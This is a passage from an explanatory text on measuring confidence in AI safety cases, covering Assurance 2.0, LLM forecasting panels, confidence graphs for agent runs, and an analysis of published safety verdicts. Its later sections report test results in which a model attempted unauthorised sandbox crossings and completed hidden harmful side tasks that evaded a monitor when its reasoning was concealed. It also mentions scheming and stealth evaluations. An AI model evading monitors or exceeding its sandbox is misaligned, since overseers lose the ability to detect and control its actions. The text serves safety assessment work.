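The restriction to certain prompts can also be partly overcome. The manufacturing model accepts only 7,840 part descriptions, so they can all be checked. For free text, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a stated distribution and combined the exact result for each prompt with a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task were risky for every model. They counted open prompts as not risky, which is cautious when the aim is to show danger. A developer who wants to show safety has to count them as risky.

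That distribution consisted of artificial attacks, and the proofs assume one way of sampling tokens. A shop with other customers or settings would need to repeat the computation, as Wadhwa and colleagues suggest adopters do. When the chain also includes the environment, the probabilities in the model need evidence too. In the 10-turn example, the assistant only just meets the limit for disclosures. If the probability of a disclosure per turn were 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the probability of a session without one would be 0.9891, and the requirement would fail. Measuring such a small probability to within 10% takes about 380,000 turns, which is 38,000 full sessions, and with that many sessions the shop could count the failures directly.

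Engineers can allow for this uncertainty by giving the model checker a range for each step instead of a single number. If each of the two failures has a probability of at most 0.0012 per turn, then at most 2.4% of sessions contain a failure. This conclusion follows from the ranges, but the ranges usually come from test data, which have their own risk of error.

The objection applies much less to proofs of failure. Spieker and colleagues' program can output the most probable reply that breaks a rule, and a person can read it and decide whether it is a problem. If it is, the model can produce a real failure, and no question about the formal definition remains. A proof that failures are rare provides no such example. To use it in a safety case, the shop must also argue that the check catches the failures it cares about and that the modelled sessions resemble real ones.

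## Degrees of belief in a safety case

Every safety case contains claims that engineers cannot settle by counting failures or running a model checker. The shop's engineers may have shown that at most 0.9% of sessions contain a disclosure, but someone still has to judge whether the login service will keep working as well as it did in the tests. A reviewer can only give such a claim a credence, or degree of belief. A reviewer who has a credence for every part may want to calculate one for the whole case.

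Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that leaves this calculation until last. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to a fragment of a safety case based on the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. (Barrett later led the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case as well.)

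### Logic before numbers

Assurance 2.0 first requires the argument to be logically sound, in a slightly looser sense than the textbook one. Every step from narrower claims to a broader one must be valid. Each of the lowest-level claims counts as true if the evidence for it passes a threshold of strength, and all of them must meet this test. The steps use only two rules, which leaves little room for mistakes. One rule joins separate claims with "and", and the other uses the side-claim to infer the whole from its parts.

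Next, the authors and outside reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a leaked address in the shop's logs. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, such as a finding that the judge missed half of all leaks. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim, as when students played the customers but real customers behave differently.

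Until someone has settled a defeater, the claim it targets is "unsupported", and so is every claim above it. If investigators refute the defeater, they can restore the claim. If they confirm it, the claim becomes false when the defeater exactly contradicts it, and stays unsupported when the defeater only raises a doubt about it. Any credence that reviewers gave a claim is meaningless while the claim is unsupported, though credences elsewhere in the argument can stand.

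If one part of a conjunction is unsupported, the whole conjunction is unsupported, just as Kleene's table makes a conjunction unknown when one part is unknown and the rest are true. For a disjunction, the rule is stricter than Kleene's table. Suppose the shop has good evidence that its human approver works but an open question about its automatic filter. Kleene's table makes "at least one of them works" true, while the rule as Barrett and colleagues state it would make the claim unsupported.

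Some doubts remain after all this. The developer must assess the risk each one poses and explicitly accept that risk before Assurance 2.0 allows anyone to calculate an overall credence.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

A reviewer can have high credence in a claim even when the evidence for it is weak, because they may have believed the claim all along. Suppose one test raises a reviewer's credence in one claim from 0.90 to 0.92, and another test raises their credence in a second claim from 0.3 to 0.8. The first claim ends up more credible, but the second test provides much stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare the credence before the evidence, P(C), with the credence after it, P(C|E). One measure is the difference between them, which is 0.02 for the first test and 0.5 for the second. Another is the logarithm of the ratio of P(C|E) to P(C).

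The same approach shows when a second test is worth running. After a first result E1, a second result E2 multiplies the credence in C by

P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1).

Given E1, the factor is large when E2 would be likely if the claim were true but is otherwise surprising. Suppose that after one clean test a reviewer has a credence of 0.8 that the assistant never discloses data, and that an assistant that never does so is certain to pass any further test. If a leaky assistant that passed the first test would also pass a reworded version of it 95% of the time, a pass on the reworded test raises the credence only to 0.81. If such an assistant would pass a quite different test only 30% of the time, a pass on that test raises the credence to 0.93.

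Someone has to supply the probabilities for these measures, and Bloomfield and Rushby give neither a procedure for finding them nor a threshold for "strong enough". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes an attempt to weigh real evidence in this way. Two members of the review team considered whether each body of test results was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They published verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests resembled real use.

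In one of the stealth tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at a long task that involved breaking rules strategically. A model without stealth would do badly at it, but so would a stealthy model that plans poorly. With invented failure probabilities of 0.95 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, the result would raise a credence of 0.5 that the model lacks stealth to only 0.58. The reviewers found moderate confirmation that the model lacked the abilities DeepMind's tasks measured, and only weak confirmation that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

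The two team members found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they judged its outputs "not directly useful". The team recommends it only if time permits. Most of the benefit seems to have come from looking for rival explanations of each result, which reviewers can do without a formula. The team did not assess confidence in the top-level claim because the case still had unresolved defeaters, and Assurance 2.0 prescribes resolving those first.

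### Seven credences in one fragment

Barrett and colleagues worked through a safety case fragment about novel cyberattacks, which nobody can test for in advance. The fragment claims that the developer would need at most 7 days to detect such an attack and take the AI offline. Three narrower claims support this, one each for detection (1 day), revising the safety case (5 days) and the shutdown (1 day). Each of the three rests on evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. A seventh component is the side-claim for the whole step, which says that the three activities follow one another without delay. All the credences are illustrative.

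| Component | Credence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim about the evidence for detection | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The developer revises the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Side-claim about the evidence for revision | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The developer takes the AI offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side-claim that the shutdown test was realistic | 0.7 | 0.3 |
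| No delays between the three activities | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine these. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total of the last column from 1. The doubts total 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which is treated as 0. The product method multiplies the credences and gives 0.17.

The paper wrongly states that the probability of at least one doubt being justified equals the sum of the doubts if they are independent, and that the method's lower bound assumes independence. Two independent doubts of 0.1 give 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. The probability reaches 0.2 only if at most one of the doubts can be justified. The sum of doubts gives the lower bound on the conjunction's probability. This bound holds however the parts depend on one another, so a reviewer can use it without first investigating their dependence.

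Multiplying the credences assumes that the components are independent, and in this fragment they probably aren't. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may serve all three activities. Without assuming independence, the conjunction bounds allow any credence from 0 to 0.6 that all seven components are true, and the product, 0.17, is only one value in that range.

A result of 0 also doesn't mean the 7-day claim is false. The paper treats the seven components as both necessary and sufficient for the claim, but they are only sufficient. If detection took 2 days and revision took 4, the first component would be false, but the AI would still be offline within 7 days. So the sum of doubts shows how much confidence this argument guarantees, and the claim may be more credible for other reasons.

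To reach 95% overall with equal credences, each of the seven components needs a credence of about 99.3% under either method. Summing the doubts gives 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929, and multiplying the credences gives 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927. The results are close because two small doubts are rarely both justified. A full safety case is much larger. If ten fragments like this one each reached 95%, the credence in all ten would be at least 0.5, or about 0.6 if they were independent.

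### Language models as a panel of experts

A credence of 99.3% in what executives will do during a crisis is hard to justify. Forecasters often use the Delphi method for judgements about the future. Experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

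1. Each copy receives a description of the event and estimates its probability.
2. If the standard deviation of the estimates is below 10 percentage points, the process stops.
3. Otherwise each copy sees a summary of the answers and estimates again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to copies whose estimates varied less from round to round.

The researchers validated the panel on 100 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions had known outcomes and were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and had a better calibration score, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The human forecasts were often more than six months newer, which favoured the humans. Questions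 on which the copies disagreed more were somewhat more likely to end in a wrong forecast, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack template would turn out to be justified. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and so resist attempts to train out its true abilities. Taken at face value, these figures imply a credence of at most 0.27 that none of the eight is justified, or about 0.0003 if the defeaters are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or weaken most of the defeaters.

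Repeating the whole procedure ten times gave standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points, which the researchers count as an advantage over human panels. The estimates are reproducible, but they may still be inaccurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes whatever roles they play. The weighting favours copies that stick to their answers, even when those answers are wrong. Good calibration on news events is also weak evidence of good calibration on the defeaters of a safety case, which have no record of past outcomes.

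### Why a more thorough case can score lower

Under both methods, adding any component with a credence below 1 lowers the result. A team that lists every assumption it can think of will therefore get a lower result than a team that lists three. Whether this is a fault depends on what the added component does.

If an added limit makes a safety claim harder to satisfy, the claim should get a lower score. The shop's three limits might each have a credence of 0.95, in which case the credence that all three hold is at least 0.85. With a fourth limit, on wrongly changed delivery addresses, also at 0.95, that minimum falls to 0.80.

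If an added claim only spells out an assumption that was already there, the score should not change. Suppose a reviewer gives the side-claim "the tests resemble real use" a credence of 0.9, then splits it into four more specific claims and gives each of them 0.9. If the four claims are independent, their conjunction has a credence of 0.66. But that conjunction is the original side-claim, which the reviewer gave 0.9. Splitting the claim therefore shows that either the reviewer overlooked some doubts at first or the four claims are far from independent.

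A second line of support for a claim should raise the claim's score, but joining the two lines with "and" lowers it. For example, Barrett and colleagues note that a developer could detect new attacks by monitoring criminal chat groups or by sharing reports with other companies' security centres. If either source is enough, the two should be joined with "or". A credence of 0.6 in each then gives at least 0.6 overall, and 0.84 if they are independent.

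Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising the computed credence with an adjustment factor set by hand when an argument takes many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. An upward adjustment also loses the only guarantee that the sum of doubts provides. In the 7-day fragment, any factor above about 3.4 would raise the product above 0.6, making the conjunction more credible than one of its parts.

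### Belief networks and belief functions

More elaborate methods try to model what the simple formulas leave out. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of claims and their possible causes, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. It can represent the shared team in the 7-day fragment. Suppose the team is well staffed with probability 0.8. If so, each of the three activities succeeds with probability 0.95, and otherwise with probability 0.5, independently in both cases. Each activity then has an overall probability of 0.86, and the probability that all three succeed is

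0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.71.

The product method would give 0.64 and the sum of doubts 0.58. The network is more accurate if its numbers are right, but it needs more of them. A claim with seven yes/no inputs can require 128 conditional probabilities, one for each combination. Standard shortcuts reduce the number by assuming that the inputs combine in a simple way, which reviewers then have to justify.

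Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave part of a credence uncommitted. The reviewer might assign 0.6 to "detection works", 0.1 to "detection fails" and 0.3 to "either". The belief that detection works is then 0.6, and its plausibility, the highest credence consistent with the evidence, is 0.9. If the reviewer assigns the same figures to the shutdown, based on independent evidence, the belief that both work is 0.36 and the plausibility is 0.81. A single credence of 0.6 would not show how much of the remaining 0.4 reflects evidence of failure rather than a lack of evidence.

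The theory's rule for combining sources can go badly wrong when they conflict, because it discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Suppose the assistant has one serious fault in its payment code, one in its records code, or none. One reviewer assigns 0.99 to the payment code and 0.01 to "no fault". Another assigns 0.99 to the records code and 0.01 to "no fault". The only combination that doesn't contradict itself is "no fault" with "no fault", so the rule gives that a belief of 1. Both reviewers were almost sure of a fault, and together they prove that there is none. (Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, devised the original example, about two doctors and a patient.)

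The upper conjunction bound for the 7-day fragment is still 0.6, no matter how sophisticated the network is. A developer who wants 95% needs better evidence for detection or a different argument.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in their book and believes each one. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and writes in the preface that this one does too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because the claim in the preface is true only if at least one statement in the book is false.

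The paradox disappears if the author thinks in credences. If the book contains 200 independent statements, each with a credence of 0.99, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.13. The author can therefore be confident in each statement and still expect at least one to be wrong. The paradox arises when the author converts each 0.99 into plain belief and then joins the statements with "and". Joining true statements this way always produces a true statement, but joining statements that are each probable, even at 0.99, can produce an improbable one.

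The design of Assurance 2.0 allows a sound case to have low numerical confidence. Its logical stage treats strongly supported claims as true and joins them with "and", so a case with 200 such claims can be sound, while the later calculation may give it a credence of 0. Barrett and colleagues sketch a summary chart for executives that shows high ratings for the evidence and the argument alongside a low numerical confidence. They expect the chart to prompt questions, and think it should.

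One response is to give up the rule and let a reviewer accept each part without accepting the whole, but this would remove one of the two rules the logical stage depends on. Another is to accept only what is certain, which would leave a safety case with almost no premises. A more practical response is to keep the rule and raise the threshold for each part as the number of parts grows, dividing the permitted doubt among them as the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error. For seven parts and a total doubt of 5%, each part must reach the 99.3% given in the fragment.

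### Do the calculations work?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway studied the published methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrate a method with an example instead of testing it by experiment or against historical cases, and that the methods can give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe to use.

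Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because they calculate credences only for arguments that have already passed the logical checks, and because their formulas are conservative. The checks should stop a broken argument from getting a high score. But the formulas are conservative only in how they combine doubts. If reviewers enter 0.99 for each of seven components where the evidence justifies 0.9, the sum-of-doubts formula gives an overall confidence of 0.93 when it should give 0.3.

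The two researchers put little weight on the absolute values. They recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues try the second use on two defeaters in the 7-day fragment. Historical attacks that went unnoticed for weeks cast doubt on the claim about detection, and commercial pressure casts doubt on the shutdown. If refuting the first doubt raises the credence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85, the product for the fragment rises from 0.17 to 0.25. If refuting the second raises the credence in shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9, the product rises only to 0.20. Other things being equal, the developer should therefore look into detection first. The sum of doubts, once rounded up, is 0 in every case, so it can't be used to choose between them.

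Comparing different versions of an argument is riskier, because a version can seem stronger by leaving assumptions out. The comparison is fair only if the assumptions of each version are stated in full.

Practitioners are mostly sceptical of using quantitative methods to gain confidence in safety cases. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 participants had negative views of these methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. The positive participant had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply the probabilities.

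### An experiment with agents' runs

A deployed system gets one safety case, so there is seldom a long record for checking the credence that the case assigns. But an AI agent can have thousands of runs, and a program can often determine whether each one succeeded. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) applies the structure of a safety case to individual runs, which allows the kind of test that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

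The method starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task and needs only the text of one completed run:

1. A language model splits the claim into narrower ones, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. It can also restate a general claim in terms of the specific task. Each claim should therefore be equivalent to the conjunction of the claims below it.
2. The same model attaches evidence from the run to each lowest-level claim and labels it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
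3. A language model gives each lowest-level claim a probability, in a separate call.
4. The product of these probabilities is the confidence that the run succeeded.

In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance by creating a case, setting its status, linking a survey and sending a notification. Each step scored between 0.93 and 0.96, and the four together scored 0.71. Adding claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the score to 0.58, even though the run had succeeded.

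In another successful run, the agent first tried a status that the system did not allow, then corrected it. The model recorded the error as evidence but not the correction, gave the policy claim 0.10 and ended with 0.08 overall. A person can find the faulty step in the graph and overrule the overall number. Under Assurance 2.0, an open doubt of this kind would have made the whole claim unsupported until someone looked into it.

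King and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks of software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), office workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and long tasks with specialised instructions (SkillsBench). The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The table compares the graphs with two simpler methods, all using the model Qwen-3.8 27B as the estimator. One simpler method uses the probability of success that Qwen gives when prompted, and the other uses the probability that Qwen assigns to the words of the agent's final action. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual success rate across ten groups of runs. The ranking score is the probability that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

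| | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 900 | 975 | 219 |
| Share that succeeded | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Calibration error, direct request | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error, word probabilities | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Calibration error, graphs | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ranking score, direct request | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Ranking score, word probabilities | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
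| Ranking score, graphs | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The graphs had the lowest calibration error on all three benchmarks, but they were hardly better than a direct request at separating good runs from bad ones, and worse on software repairs. A method can have low calibration error even if it cannot rank runs at all. On SWE-Bench Verified, the word probabilities stayed close to the overall success rate for nearly every run, which gave a low calibration error and a ranking no better than guessing.

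Building a graph did little by itself to reduce calibration error. On a separate set of runs, a model given the finished graph had an error of 0.35 when it produced a single overall probability, compared with 0.38 without a graph. Scoring the lowest-level claims one by one and multiplying the results reduced the error to 0.10.

### What the product hides

Multiplying the claims' probabilities assumes that the claims are independent once the text of the run is known. King and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation and compare it with other rules on the same graphs. For office workflows, the calibration error was 0.13 for the product, 0.22 for the lower conjunction bound, 0.28 for the upper bound (the lowest of the claims' probabilities) and 0.51 for the average. As with grades, averaging let high scores on some requirements mask failures on others.

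This result doesn't show that the claims are independent. Language models tend to be overconfident about agents' work, and multiplying many of their estimates lowers the overall estimate, so the overconfidence and a wrong assumption of independence may partly cancel. Rescaling each method's output on labelled runs partly checks for this by correcting general overconfidence. On office workflows, it cut the error of the direct request from 0.49 to 0.16, so simple overconfidence explained much of the original gap. The graphs still did better after the same rescaling, with an error of 0.07.

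Three language models checked a sample of 300 graphs and judged that only 14% to 59% of Qwen's restatements kept the meaning of the original claim, depending on the benchmark and the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, built graphs that met the requirements better, but its confidence was less well calibrated, with errors between 0.16 and 0.24. On office workflows, its average confidence was 0.15, although 39% of the runs succeeded. The more faithful decomposition may have given a worse final number because the claims share causes and the product counts the same doubt several times, or because the individual claims were scored more strictly.

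The shop could use such graphs, which cost 4 to 7 cents per run in these experiments, to choose which of the refund assistant's sessions a person should check. The graphs could not establish that the assistant keeps to its limits, because even the lowest calibration error on the three main benchmarks was 9 percentage points, nine times the failure rate the shop allows for each part.

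## One published claim that rests on several kinds of evidence

All three of the refund assistant's limits concern failure rates. In real safety claims about large models, the parts have much less in common. When the company Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it published the results of its safety tests in a long document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains three verdicts on catastrophic risk: the model cannot replace the experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, AI has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's own AI development, and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

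Anthropic gives these three verdicts separately. We join them with "and" as an example, to see what it would take to support all three at once.

### The three verdicts side by side

The first two verdicts refer to thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The wording in the table comes from the system card, and most of the results come from the summary in Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

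| | Novel weapons | Pace of AI development | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "not CB-2 capabilities (relating to the synthesis of novel weapons)" | "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development" | "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" |
| Tests cited | Automated biology tests, attempts by experts to get useful help | Internal measures of pace, engineering problems that staff had solved, outside tests by METR | Hidden side tasks, attempts to leave a sandbox, an automated audit of behaviour |
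| Kind of outcome | Scores and expert opinion | An estimated ratio and a score | Failure rates, severity grades and credences in words |
| Threshold | In words: substituting for scarce human expertise | A doubling of pace, and a mark of 85% for the score | No number given |
| Step from result to verdict | The model has the same weaknesses as an earlier one that fell short | Anthropic has not observed a doubling, and the score is below the mark | The model adds no risk beyond an assessment from August |

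None of the three is a test with a known error risk, so the intersection-union test cannot give an error risk for the conjunction.

### Novel weapons: a verdict by comparison

Opus 5.5 scored about as well on the biology tests as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier and judged below CB-2. The experts who tried to get help from Opus 5.5 found the same weaknesses as before. It had trouble producing original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature because it relied on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise did not notice. Anthropic concludes that such a model cannot substitute for a scarce expert.

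Besides the test results, the inference requires that Mythos 5.1 really be below the threshold and that a team of weapons developers be unable to work around its weaknesses. A team that already has a few good scientists might catch the model's errors itself. It is a matter of judgement, not of test scores, whether that team would still lack something that only a rare expert could supply.

Anthropic extends this reasoning to its smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. They are less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so the company infers that they are also below CB-2. The inference is reasonable if a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at the skills that matter for weapons. But a weaker model can still be better at a particular skill. For example, Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

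The threshold has changed over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company policies, an earlier wording of CB-2 referred to assisting expert teams with moderate resources. The later wording requires the model to be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but read literally, the later wording is harder to meet, so "below CB-2" is a weaker assurance under it.

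Outsiders can hardly repeat these tests, because Anthropic ran them on the underlying model and the public version has filters that block much of the relevant biology. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* assesses the public evidence for the verdict on Mythos 5.1 and notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. The verdict on Opus 5.5 draws on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so doubts about the Mythos 5.1 verdict apply to it too.

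### The pace of AI development: below a doubling, or undecided?

The second verdict is also a compound claim. As Anthropic summarises it, a model crosses the higher autonomy threshold if it could do the work of large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up that work. By De Morgan's law, a model stays below the threshold only if it could do neither.

Anthropic's clearest number concerns the first half of the threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. If 85% is the minimum for replacing researchers, Opus 5.5 cannot replace them. Anthropic does not explain in its summary when or how it set that mark. The score also has no bearing on the second half, since an AI system can double a laboratory's pace without replacing anyone in it.

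The wording of the second half matters a lot. "Our measures do not show a doubling" is true if the pace has not doubled, but also if the measures are too imprecise to tell. The claim that the pace has not doubled is stronger, and needs evidence that would have revealed a doubling.

METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to find out whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so (METR 2026). METR had 10 working days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a budget. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

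Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own verdict. METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. Both statements can be true, because any finding that doesn't refute a verdict is consistent with it, including an undecided one.

Six weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that researchers still used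 AI mainly as an assistant.

As a rough calculation, if 80% of the extra growth comes from AI, a total pace of 1.9 times the old one means that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old one. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old pace, because 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. The interval for the total, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both 1.9 and 2.25, so these figures neither establish nor refute the claim that AI has not doubled the pace.

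Some of METR's own staff draw a stronger conclusion from the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra as writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems to have been crossed already. But the estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

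The September verdict may still have been correct when Anthropic published it, despite the November figures. Those figures include unreleased models, one of which finished training only in September or October, and "sustained" presumably requires the faster pace to last for some time. But anyone relying on the verdict in November needs to know its date. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied by promising a company report on where it stands relative to its policy.

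Outsiders can review this part only as far as Anthropic permits. Anyone can pay to run Opus 5.5 on public tasks, but the data on the pace of development is internal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an unpublished supplement with some of Anthropic's monitoring results, which the company gave METR for a review of an earlier risk report, from February 2026. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

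### Misalignment: what "low" rests on

Several of the results behind the third verdict are ordinary counts. In one test, another Claude model built scenarios that tempted Opus 5.5 to leave its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary without permission in 1.5% of cases. All of these attempts were graded "low severity". The model only read data behind a weak barrier, stopped when it met a stronger one, and reported what it had done.

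This rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to provoke the behaviour. The summary also gives the percentage without the number of cases, so readers cannot compute an upper confidence bound. The grade and the rate are both useful, but a catastrophe would have to come from a rarer and worse kind of act, and a few mild attempts provide little evidence about such acts.

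Another test measured whether Opus 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could read the model's written reasoning, as Anthropic says its monitoring does in practice, it almost always caught the model. When the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The reassuring result therefore depends on the model's reasoning staying readable and revealing what the model is doing.

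The verdict comes from the August *Risk Report*, which argues from eight claims. It grades most of them in words. For example, it is "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, and "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they had it. The seventh claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is a side-claim covering the possibility that the other seven leave something out.

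Four narrower claims, graded "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", support the "very unlikely" conclusion. The conclusion can be more credible than any of them because they are separate lines of evidence for it, such as experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. If it were a conjunction of the four, it couldn't be more credible than its parts. Suppose we start from even odds and each line divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three. If the lines are independent, the probability falls to about 1.2%. If they all depend on one shared assumption, for instance that hidden misalignment would have left visible traces, they may count for little more than a single line, which would put the probability near 25%. The reported conclusion requires the lines to be largely independent, and adding more lines of the same kind can't establish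 that.

"Low" is hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, Anthropic raised the grade from "very low" in August because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, so the grade reflects both how large the risk is and how sure Anthropic is about it. Second, the August report came out before Opus 5.5, so the verdict also depends on Anthropic's stated belief that the new model is no riskier than the ones the report assessed.

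An outsider could run sandbox scenarios on the public model and count the attempts. Concluding "low" from those counts requires judgement. METR did not draw that conclusion, and stated in its September summary that it does not assess whether Opus 5.5 has any particular alignment properties. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

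### A trial that leaves a claim open

Even a careful experiment with people can leave a claim undecided. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. Some of the 153 participants could use language models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. For groups of nearly equal size, these are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76.

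Too few people finished for the comparison to rule out much. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.8. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, many of which novices did manage. They estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because that interval includes both 1 and 2, the trial neither establishes nor rules out the claim that AI gives novices no help, or the claim that it at least doubles their success.

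The trial bears on CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, not on CB-2. Its models are also more than a year older than Opus 5.5, so even a precise result would not have applied to Opus 5.5 without further argument. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it treats its strongest models as if they did. This is the cautious rule for undecided sessions, which counts them as failures.

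Anthropic does not apply the CB-1 rule to the pace of development. It reports that it has not observed a doubling, and it counts the model as below the threshold. Under the CB-1 rule, that threshold would count as crossed after METR's November report. A compound claim is hard to interpret when its parts follow different rules for undecided evidence, unless the report states the rule for each part.

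### Why a rate, a grade and a credence don't multiply

Turning these results into one safety score would mix a frequency, a severity grade and a credence. Suppose a reviewer takes the 98.5% of sandbox cases without an attempt, converts the severity grade "low" to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is harmless, and adds an invented credence of 0.9 that the model is below CB-2. Multiplying them gives 0.985 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.71.

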